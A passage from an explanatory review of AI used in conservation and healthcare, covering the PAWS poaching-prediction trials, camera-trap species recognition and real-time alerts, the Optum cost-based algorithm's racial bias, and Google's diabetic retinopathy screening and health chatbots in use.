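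The records also have one-sided noise, meaning that only the records of no poaching can be wrong. A snare is clear evidence of poaching, but rangers who find nothing may have walked past one. As an invented example, suppose that 20 cells in every 100 contain snares, and that rangers find them 20% of the time if they walk one kilometre through a cell and 70% of the time if they walk five. After short walks through 100 cells, rangers would record poaching in 4 and no poaching in 96, and 16 of those 96 records would be wrong. After long walks, they would record no poaching in 86 cells, and only 6 of those records would be wrong.

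PAWS deals with this by filtering out the least reliable negatives. The researchers train 20 models for each Ugandan park and 10 for Srepok. Each model has its own minimum patrol distance and excludes "no poaching" records from cells where rangers covered less than that. All the models keep every record of poaching, because a snare is evidence of poaching however short the patrol that found it. A higher minimum gives cleaner data but less of it, so the researchers combine the models, weighting them to best predict records kept out of training. Discarding negatives while keeping every positive makes poaching look more common than it is, so PAWS's scores are safer to use for ranking cells than as literal probabilities.

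The filtering improved predictions on stored data. Xu and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen cell where rangers found poaching above one where they didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Filtering raised the score by 0.1 on average across parks and types of model. With the researchers' preferred type of model, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 in Murchison Falls and from 0.62 to 0.78 in Srepok. But this test relies on what rangers found, so it has the same gaps as the training data. Testing the predictions in places that rangers had neglected required sending people there.

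### Planning a patrol

PAWS can also turn its predictions into patrol routes by treating patrolling as a game between rangers and poachers. In each cell, a poacher decides whether to set snares based partly on how heavily rangers patrol there. Rangers score a point for each cell where they find snares, so their expected score in a cell is the chance that a poacher sets snares there multiplied by the chance that rangers find them if so. Xu and colleagues estimate poachers' behavior from the records, whereas the simplest security games assume that the attacker always makes the best possible choice.

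Rangers only know about the snares they find, so patrol records don't separate the chance that a snare is present from the chance that rangers find it. The model therefore predicts the product of the two chances, written g, for any distance patrolled. In some cells g levels off quickly, so walking further there adds little. The planner picks the set of routes with the highest total g from those that rangers could follow.

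Some predictions are little better than guesses, because rangers have seldom visited the cell or any cell like it. The researchers use a kind of model called a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a measure of its own uncertainty, ν, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The planner then maximises the total of

U = g − βgν

where β, also between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the plan is. Suppose that g is 0.30 in one cell and 0.25 in another, but the first prediction is very uncertain (ν = 0.8) and the second is fairly solid (ν = 0.2). With β at 0, the planner ignores uncertainty and prefers the first cell. With β at 1, the first cell is worth only 0.06 and the second 0.20. The preference switches when β passes about 0.26.

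Xu and colleagues say that planning in this way increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but they calculated this figure rather than measuring it on patrols. They made one plan with the penalty for uncertainty and one without, then scored both using the formula that includes the penalty. The first plan was designed to get the highest possible score on that formula, so it was almost certain to score at least as high as the second. The 30% difference shows that the penalty changes the routes a good deal, but not that the new routes are better.

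One good reason for caution is that rangers who keep finding nothing may stop trusting the system. But the penalty on uncertainty also steers patrols away from places where the model's predictions are least certain. In Murchison Falls this is mainly the south-east, which has few patrol posts and few large mammals. If poachers moved there, rangers following a cautious plan would be slow to notice. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could instead use the uncertainty scores to send patrols where they would learn the most. Sending some patrols into uncertain cells makes sense for a manager who will accept finding fewer snares this month in return for a better map next year.

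The scoring also gives rangers a point for finding snares but none for deterring poachers, so a patrol that scared every poacher out of a cell would score zero there. A planner that follows this scoring will favour places where poachers keep coming back.

### The blind field tests

The field tests examined PAWS's predictions but not its routes. In Murchison Falls, Xu and colleagues picked blocks of four cells that the model rated as high, medium or low risk. They chose places that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model couldn't succeed by identifying well-known hotspots. In Srepok, they excluded the half of the sanctuary that rangers had patrolled most, then picked five blocks of nine cells for each level of risk. The park manager helped make the final choice, preferring blocks near roads and in the core zone. In both parks, rangers knew which areas to visit but not how the model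 had rated them.

Each cell where rangers found any poaching counts once in the table, however many snares it held. The rates per kilometre are calculated from the published totals.

| Trial | Measure | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | Cells with poaching found | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| | Kilometres patrolled | 72 | 32 | 13 |
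| | Cells with finds per km | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | Cells with poaching found | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| | Kilometres patrolled | 197 | 83 | 45 |
| | Cells with finds per km | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | Cells with poaching found | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| | Kilometres patrolled | 104 | 111 | 84 |
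| | Cells with finds per km | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | Cells with poaching found | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |
| | Kilometres patrolled | 72 | 70–89 | 70–89 |
| | Cells with finds per km | 0.10 | 0.02–0.03 | 0 |

Rangers found the most poaching per cell in high-risk areas in all four trials. But in the first Murchison Falls trial, they found poaching about twice as often per kilometre walked in low-risk areas as in high-risk ones. They had walked about 4 kilometres in each high-risk cell and only 1.3 in each low-risk cell, which gave them a much better chance of finding any poaching in the high-risk cells.

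Xu and colleagues say they counted by cell because the model predicts yes or no for each cell, regardless of patrol effort. This seems to conflict with their planner, which needs a prediction for every level of effort. Even if the prediction is only yes or no, rangers are more likely to confirm a "yes" the longer they look.

Counting by kilometre is biased in the other direction. Once rangers have found one snare in a cell, walking further there adds kilometres, but finding more snares adds no points. They may also have walked further in some cells because they had just found a snare and were looking for more. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra walking as a sign that the rangers' own judgement agreed with the model, which is also possible.

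The reversal remains after a rough correction for repeat finds, which treats every kilometre as an equal chance of making the first find in a cell. But the low-risk rate in the first trial comes from two cells, and would have halved with one fewer. The differences per cell are also weak evidence, since chance alone would produce differences that large about 70% of the time. The first trial is therefore too small to count for or against PAWS. In the second, the low-risk areas had clearly lower find rates by either measure, although the high- and medium-risk areas were almost level per kilometre. The researchers' p-value of about 0.01 for Murchison Falls pools the two trials and is not adjusted for effort.

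The Srepok trials are much better evidence, because rangers covered similar distances at each level of risk. They made at least three times as many finds per kilometre in high-risk areas as in medium-risk areas, and found nothing in more than 150 kilometres of patrols in low-risk areas. The published p-values, 0.023 and 0.007, probably overstate the certainty, because the statistical test treats neighbouring cells as independent, while a poacher may well lay a line of snares across several. In the first trial, the 42 high-risk cells came from only five blocks.

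PAWS can probably distinguish dangerous areas from quiet ones in places that rangers seldom visit. But neither park's test included areas that rangers had chosen themselves, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well without it. PAWS may be most useful for showing rangers where they don't need to go. Srepok has only 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres, so being able to skip a fifth of that area helps a lot.

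### Finding snares and reducing poaching

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is the most striking result from the tests, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and other things had changed too. It was the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that are impassable for the rest of the year. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers as two years earlier. Patrols were also entering neglected areas where snares may have accumulated for years, and the first sweep of such an area would find many snares however the area was chosen.

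Many of the snares may have come from outside the test areas. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells within the test blocks over two months, so at least 13 of the 32 were outside the blocks. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, which compared a month of patrols with historical averages. They say factors other than the model may have explained part of the increase.

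Even if PAWS was responsible for every extra snare removed, poaching might not have fallen. Xu and colleagues count each snare removed as one animal's life potentially saved. Removing snares surely saved some animals, but Gurumurthy and colleagues put the cost of making one at between 50 cents and two dollars, so a poacher can easily replace it or set another in the next valley.

To measure poaching, researchers have to estimate how many snares rangers miss. *Addressing the Southeast Asian snaring crisis* (2024) made this estimate from 11 years of patrol records in two protected areas in Viet Nam, where rangers had removed snares intensively. The area with snares fell by about 37% (95% range 5% to 59%), but almost a third of the land still had snares at the end. According to a press release on the science news service idw, most of the fall came in the first six years, and snaring then levelled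 off even though the patrols continued. Snaring remained worst in remote parts of the forest. There was no comparison area without patrols, so the fall may have had other causes, but the plateau suggests there are limits to how far finding snares can stop people from setting them.

That could be an argument for PAWS if patrols were missing the remote areas because nobody had told them to go there. But the rangers could equally have known about those areas and been unable to reach them often enough.

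### PAWS since the tests

In 2019 Xu and colleagues expected PAWS to become part of SMART within a year, which would have made it available to more than 800 parks. SMART later released a trial version with the seventh edition of its software, and describes a visit by the Harvard team to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize to test it. Rangers there already knew some of the areas that PAWS marked as high risk. On patrol they found hunting bait and signs of illegal logging. The main threats there are loggers and hunters with guns, whereas earlier tests had shown only that PAWS could predict snares. The visit produced useful feedback but no measured results.

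SMART's backers are combining it with EarthRanger, a rival program that shows rangers and animals on a live map, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026). Many parks had been running both and had trouble managing their data across the two. WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* says that parks using only SMART will be able to move to the new desktop program once it is available. Prediction tools will have to work with the new program if parks are to use them widely.

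*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WildFlow, a newer prediction method that separates the chance that there is poaching in a cell from the chance that a patrol finds it. PAWS combines the two. In WildFlow, a patrol that finds nothing counts as weak evidence that there is no poaching, instead of being fully trusted or discarded. Suppose a cell has a 30% chance of containing snares, and each visit has a 40% chance of finding them if they are there. The chance that the cell contains snares falls to 20% after one visit without a find, and to 3% after five.

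WildFlow also models neighbouring cells together, because a patrol in one cell can push poachers into the next. It uses flow matching, a technique related to the one behind many image generators. These methods normally start from random noise and need a lot of data, which parks don't have. WildFlow instead starts from a simple linear model's forecast, with a little noise added, and learns to adjust that forecast.

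Kong and colleagues used stored records to measure how well each method ranked the rare cells with finds at the top. WildFlow scored 0.411 in Murchison Falls, 7% above the best alternative (0.384), and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, 10% above the best alternative (0.186). The simple linear model did surprisingly well, scoring 0.367 in Murchison Falls and finishing second in Queen Elizabeth. The comparison covered only groups of cells around the worst hotspots and did not include the combination of filtered models that rangers had tried in the field, so it doesn't show that WildFlow would beat PAWS on patrol.

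Kong and colleagues plan to test it in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria. Rangers will again visit high-, medium- and low-risk areas without knowing which is which, but this time the researchers intend to keep patrol effort similar across the three. They will also count snares per kilometre, which should prevent the ambiguity of the first Murchison Falls trial. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

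Better pilots of this kind can show that a model ranks areas correctly, but measuring its effect on poaching requires comparing patrols that use it with patrols that don't. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, call for more research on the effects of conservation decisions and note that randomised trials can be too expensive or impractical. A park could choose at random which ranger posts follow the model each season, then survey all the areas in the same way. Poachers moving between areas would distort the comparison, so the areas would have to be large or far apart.

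### Recognising animals at new sites

A camera trap can watch a place all the time, while patrols see it for an hour or two every few weeks, but waving grass can also set off the camera. In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia, rangers' cameras had taken 925,088 pictures. A program called MegaDetector, which finds animals, people and vehicles without naming the species, cut the number people had to examine to 172,290. Processing took two months instead of six, according to Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026), and the rangers spent the time they saved on managing land, identifying species and recording local languages. The program saves time whether or not the animals benefit, but the value of that saving for monitoring also depends on how many animals were in the discarded pictures.

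Naming the species is harder, particularly at a site that wasn't in the training data. A fixed camera trap takes thousands of pictures with the same background. If most of the hyenas in the training data walked past the same fallen tree, a model can learn to associate the tree with hyenas. It will then do very well on other pictures from that camera and badly elsewhere. Splitting the pictures at random between training and testing hides this problem because both sets then include pictures from the same cameras, so a fair test needs pictures from cameras that weren't used in training.

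Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, used 31,131 pictures from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi to compare four models that a conservation group could download. In two of them, MegaDetector finds the animal, then a second model identifies it from a close crop that excludes most of the background. One of these, DeepFaune-SSA, is a regional model trained on about 52,000 pictures to recognise 33 kinds of African animal. The other, Google's SpeciesNet, is a global model with more than 2,000 labels, trained on over 65 million pictures. The remaining two models, YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, find and identify animals in a single step and were trained on the same regional pictures as DeepFaune-SSA.

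| Model | Found an animal | Named the exact species |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA (regional, two stages) | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet (global, two stages) | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x (regional, one stage) | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x (regional, one stage) | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The species-identification scores cover 27,678 of the pictures, because the rest showed animals that were not on DeepFaune-SSA's species list but were closely related to ones that were. The model's accuracy hardly varied between desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the background.

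The one-step models failed mainly because they missed about a quarter of the animals. They learned to detect animals from one regional collection, whereas MegaDetector learned from millions of pictures from around the world. Detecting animals is much the same task everywhere, so a group can use a global detector and train only the species identification stage on local species.

SpeciesNet almost always detected the animal but often did not identify its species. When its confidence in a species is low, it gives a broader label such as "mammal" or "bovidae", the family that includes buffalo, antelope, cattle and goats. It named a species in only 57% of pictures, and 94% of those identifications were correct. It gave a correct broader label in another 32% of pictures, bringing the total share of correct answers to about 85%.

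A correct but broad label can be useless in an alert system, though. Rangers give the system a list of species, and it sends a message when it assigns one of those labels to a picture with enough confidence. If they want to know about buffalo near a village, a picture labelled "bovidae" won't trigger an alert, because the label doesn't match "buffalo". Adding "bovidae" to the list would make every passing impala trigger one too. Fergus therefore counted broad labels as wrong. In a survey, where a person reviews the pictures afterwards, the same caution is a strength, because "bovidae" gives the reviewer a starting point, while they might miss a confident mistake.

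The gap between 90% and 53% thus partly reflects what the models were designed to do. Fergus used SpeciesNet's standard settings and acknowledges that the model could name more species if users accepted more errors. He also released DeepFaune-SSA himself, and independent testers might have made different choices. Still, he published his scoring code and the pictures are public, so others can check the result.

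Every picture in the test contained an animal, so the test can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm over moving grass, which rangers would care about a great deal. DeepFaune-SSA also labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos, although the test pictures contained no giant pangolins or bongos. A park might want alerts for rare animals like these. Where aardvarks are common and pangolins are very rare, a model with excellent overall accuracy could still be wrong most of the time when it reports a pangolin.

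### Real-time alerts

An ordinary camera trap stores its pictures until somebody collects the memory card, which may take months. A real-time system has to recognise the animal or person and get a message out while a ranger can still do something. Fergus compares several designs, which differ mainly in where the recognition happens:

- On a distant server. The camera sends every picture over the mobile network. The server can run a large model, but the system needs a good signal and depends on whoever runs the server.
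- In or beside the camera. TrailGuard AI recognises tigers and people inside the camera and sends an alert in about 30 seconds. A system in Gabon, where there was no mobile signal, sent only the name of the species by satellite and took a median of just over seven minutes. These devices need little bandwidth, but have room only for smaller models.
- On a computer that the conservation group owns. Fergus's own system, Trap Tracker RT, works this way, so pictures need not leave the site, which matters because cameras also photograph people.

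*Project SPARROW and the Future of Conservation Technology* (Lavista Ferres, Chalmers and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's SPARROW, a solar-powered unit that collects pictures and sound from nearby devices and analyses them on site. To save power, it can send its results once a day by satellite or mobile network, but it turns on the transmitter immediately if it detects something on its list. Units in Colombia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States collected more than two million pictures and recordings in their first 190 days.

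In Fergus's laboratory tests on a powerful desktop computer, Trap Tracker RT sent an alert about six seconds after a picture had finished uploading. He estimates 8 to 20 seconds on a computer closer to a laptop. The upload can take 40 seconds on a weak signal. An early version of the software opened a picture one second into such an upload, found no animal in the part that had arrived, and sent no alert. The system now waits until the file is complete.

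In the field, an earlier system from the same group struggled with weak signals in a South African reserve, where elephants also destroyed some of the cameras. In Uganda, it reported a giant pangolin within four minutes. Five organisations in Britain and Kenya now use Trap Tracker RT, but Fergus reports no measurements of how well it works for them. One Kenyan project has used it since September 2026 to reduce conflict between people and elephants. When a camera recognises an elephant, the alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well that the animals share with the local community, so no ranger has to be free to respond. But the project still uses YOLO26x, which missed about a quarter of the animals in Fergus's test, and the valve stays shut when the model misses an elephant.

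Detecting poachers does not necessarily reduce poaching. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of whether it does, found no statistical evidence that cameras, or any of the other nine law-enforcement measures it examined, reduced poaching. The study covered 11 reserves in and around South Africa's Kruger National Park, where poachers killed 1,985 rhinos between 2017 and 2023. The reserves had installed 671 cameras to detect poachers, some of them with AI, and spent about $74 million on protection, mostly on detecting and catching people. The cameras with AI spotted many poachers, and the reserves' efforts together led to more than 700 arrests.

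They suggest several reasons. Corrupt staff told criminal gangs where cameras and rangers were. Courts often released suspects on bail, and some went back to poaching. Poverty made it easy for gangs to replace anyone who was caught. Cutting off the rhinos' horns, which leaves poachers little to steal, reduced poaching by about 78% (95% range 38–92%) and used 1.2% of the money. Reserves removed the horns at different times, and poaching fell abruptly after each operation, so horn removal explains the decline much better than a general trend does.

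The finding on cameras is weaker than the one on horns. Reserves had added cameras gradually and alongside other measures, and Kuiper and colleagues warn that their data may have been too sparse to detect a benefit. The range of estimates for each measure includes both no reduction in poaching and a useful one. The result may also not apply to snares. A ranger who finds a snare can remove it before it catches anything, even if nobody is ever arrested, but spotting an armed poacher on camera doesn't by itself stop him.

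## What was found when health systems were studied in use

Trials and field tests measure outcomes that researchers chose beforehand, so they can miss problems nobody expected. Other researchers have watched health AI in everyday use, or reviewed the records of a system that had been running for years. Two of their studies are now standard references because each found a serious fault in a system that had looked accurate on stored data.

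### Choosing patients by what they will cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so an algorithm ranks patients, much as SAHELI ranks mothers. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used product sold by the health services company Optum. By industry estimates, health systems apply algorithms of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

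The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and bills but not race, and predicts what their care will cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients whose predicted cost was above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling anyone above the 55th.

Cost is a proxy for need, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that it was a reasonable choice. Sicker people usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and the programmes exist partly to save money. But the proxy fails if equally sick people get different amounts of care. In an invented example, a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition for a White patient but $1,500 for a Black patient, who finds it harder to get appointments. Four patients are competing for two places on a programme.

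| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Gets a place by cost | Gets a place by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (White) | 5 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Q (White) | 4 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| R (Black) | 5 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| S (Black) | 3 | $4,500 | No | No |

An algorithm that predicted all four costs perfectly would choose Q over R, even though R is sicker. Anyone who checked its predictions against the bills would find no mistakes. Removing race from its inputs would not help either, because the difference is already in the bills.

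Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Care for Black and White patients with the same score later cost roughly the same, so by the industry's usual test the algorithm worked equally well for both. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some were getting care late. All the patients were insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap.

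The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients on either side were equally ill. The estimate shows how large the disparity was, but it depends on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is information no algorithm has in advance.

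A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three algorithms on the same data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
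| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, and that group had about 40% more of the chronic illness. But it identified less of the future spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money. It also still assumes that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care, and Sharma and Wilder's comparison of trials gives reason to doubt that need predicts benefit well.

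### What doctors, patients and auditors could see

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, offers an explanation: clinicians see one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a system performs across a population. Its main example is a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts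 were false.

Patients could not have found the fault in Optum's algorithm by themselves. A Black patient might have known that she struggled to see a specialist, but not her score or who got a place ahead of her. She could have helped much earlier, when the company was deciding what to predict, by explaining that a low bill can mean somebody went without care. The company could also have learned this from researchers, who had known for at least two decades that hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

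Consultation could therefore have raised the suspicion, but measuring the disparity and finding which target would reduce it required data. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Obermeyer calling for basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". Such an audit was feasible here because it needed only past records.

A hospital may not need many patient records to identify a less biased prediction target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which did so using 1,024 records. Its developers tested it on the example of spending used as a measure of health, where they already knew which target was less biased. A hospital would also need to know which groups to compare and have a measure of health other than spending.

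Optum repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding came from one algorithm at one hospital, but Optum's replication makes it unlikely that the hospital was unusual. When Obermeyer's team and Optum tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

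That improvement came from a test on stored records, which didn't measure what happened to patients. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. New York's regulators told the company in a letter that its product "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients", Government Technology reported. No later audit of the product in use appears to be public, so it is unclear whether hospitals got the corrected version or how well it works.

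### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google tested an AI system for diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand, which has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist. Specialists typically replied within two weeks, but nurses often saved up several weeks of normal-looking pictures before sending them. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, whereas Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

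According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the AI had detected 97% of cases that needed referral in stored pictures from the national screening programme, compared with 74% for human graders. It wrongly flagged 4% of patients who didn't need referral, compared with 2% for the graders.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they watched screening sessions and interviewed staff.

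The system was designed to reject poor pictures, because a blurred or dark area might hide signs of disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told patients with rejected pictures to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures.

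The earlier test could not have revealed this problem, because its 25,326 pictures were all "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. In a rough calculation for 100 patients who don't need a specialist, with one picture each, the AI would send 4 to a specialist unnecessarily if every picture were clear. If it rejected 20 pictures and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, and staff referred everyone affected, about 23 patients would make an unnecessary trip.

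Internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload each picture for analysis. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. while staff screened only 10 people in two hours. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could require time, money and travel.

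The system helped when it worked. Beede said that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with it. Nurses also hoped to use its results to back up their own readings, which doctors often dismissed.

### What the nurses knew

The nurses knew which rooms were dark, how slow the internet was, how many people were waiting and what a trip to another clinic would cost a patient. Most also felt they could tell whether an eye looked abnormal, but not how serious the disease was. A nurse with a slightly blurred picture of an apparently healthy eye therefore had useful information that the original procedure didn't use. This didn't justify letting nurses overrule the system freely, since their skill at reading pictures varied and a wrong guess could cause someone to lose their sight.

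Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the developers would have prevented these failures by involving nurses and patients before deployment. She is probably right about the lighting, the internet and the travel, which nurses at the clinics could have described. But she also reports that the researchers did fieldwork both before and after deployment, and the problems still arose.

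The developers could not have learned from interviews how many pictures the system would reject, because nurses didn't know how strict its quality threshold was and the developers didn't know what ordinary clinic pictures looked like. They could have estimated the rejection rate to within roughly five percentage points by running the software on about 300 unselected pictures from the clinics. They would still have had to ask nurses and patients what a rejection meant for them, because a rejected picture is a minor nuisance if a specialist is down the corridor but a serious one if the patient loses a day's pay.

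Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says that the team responded to what they saw by having eye specialists review rejected pictures alongside the patient's records, instead of staff referring those patients automatically. This spared some people a needless journey, but it used the time of eye specialists, whose shortage was the reason for trying AI.

### The same system after 600,000 patients

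A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened at clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with poor vision or images the AI couldn't read, as well as those with eye disease. Retinal specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the study doesn't show how safe the system would be without this check.

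More recent evidence comes from India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had specialists examine pictures from 4,537 randomly sampled patients at 45 sites. Among pictures the AI could grade, it identified 97.0% of the most serious cases and correctly ruled out serious disease in 96.4% of the others. It rated the few serious cases it missed as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so none of the 146 patients with serious disease went without one. With so few cases, the true share of such patients left without a referral could be as high as 2.5%. Some of the researchers work for Google, which developed the system.

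The AI could not grade 20.9% of the pictures, about the same share as in Thailand. Specialists couldn't grade 13.1% either, so poor picture quality explains much of the problem, and the AI's stricter standard seems to account for the rest. The rejection rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that older people more often have clouded eyes or pupils that don't open fully. Some of them may need to see a specialist anyway.

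The Indian clinics do more to get a usable picture. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye and, if none is good enough, use drops to widen the pupils. But a patient still gets a referral if one eye has no readable photograph. Brant and colleagues explain that the image-quality threshold is deliberately strict so that the AI judges only clear pictures, and that each institution could in principle relax it. The right setting depends on how far patients have to travel and how many specialists there are, and local staff know both better than the developer does.

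Google (2025) announced that it would expand the service with its partner Perceptra to screen a million underserved people in Thailand. Its partners in India and Thailand together aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. If the AI failed to read the pictures from a fifth of those screenings, more than a million people would need another photograph, a specialist's review or a trip.

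Other systems may do much worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems for use in Indian public health. They detected between 59.7% and 97.7% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared between 14% and 96% of healthy ones. A programme using the system that cleared only 14% would refer most of its healthy patients, so before buying a product, health ministries need to test it on their own retinal images.

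### Chatbots for patients and health workers

Language models can also do well in tests but perform poorly in use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers consulted them about a medical problem, the results were worse than with a Google search because of how people asked their questions. A worried person may leave out relevant facts that an exam question would include.

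Researchers have begun to study chatbots that non-profits and health programmes provide, but the studies are small and the researchers are closely involved in the services they study. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers and their supervisors in Rajasthan, India. Khushi Baby, a non-profit, helped run it for three and a half months in 2024. Before the launch, the researchers compared its answers with ones that a doctor, a nurse-midwife and another health worker had written independently. Once it was in use, they recorded the conversations and interviewed participants.

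Throughout the study, a field worker regularly phoned the participants to solve problems and encourage them. Such calls are a good way to learn what obstacles people face, but the records therefore show how health workers use a chatbot with ongoing help. A state-wide service could hardly afford to give everyone that help.

*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a chatbot about menstrual health, a taboo subject. People on the project continuously reviewed the chatbot's conversations and revised the material it based its answers on. The researchers call this "invisible labor" that was essential for safety and cultural fit, and say it is an open question whether anyone could automate it or sustain it in a larger service.

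In this case, the users' questions revealed the faults. Consulting users beforehand would have been useful but probably not enough, since people may ask a chatbot things they would never raise in a design meeting. Someone with medical and cultural knowledge then has to read the answers, which means reading very private conversations.

Review work grows with the number of conversations. If a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation, 100,000 conversations a month would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. A programme could instead read a random sample of a thousand. This would give a good estimate of how often the chatbot makes common mistakes, but if one conversation in 10,000 contained dangerous advice, there would be ten a month, and the sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time. A small pilot in which staff read every conversation is therefore weak evidence that a large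 service would be safe without that review.

An audit also can't find faults in something nobody has thought to measure. In a study involving the non-profit Noora Health, Khullar and colleagues (2025) found that care workers hoped for more from an AI system than the existing measures of its success covered. They analysed this gap with the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges an arrangement by what it enables people to do and be. A system could score well on every existing measure and still disappoint the workers. The team would need to consult workers before deciding what counts as success, because later tests will cover only what the team has chosen.

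### How common such failures are

These studies don't show how often health AI fails in use. They cover one ranking algorithm, one retinal system in depth and a few chatbots, which are not a random sample of deployments. Researchers may choose systems where they expect problems, and striking failures are easier to publish than uneventful deployments. Both would make failures seem more common than they are.

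Other influences, however, keep faults out of the published literature. Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, and Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large-scale report on how any approved eye-disease AI performed after its launch. Reviewing more published studies would not reveal faults in systems that nobody has checked.

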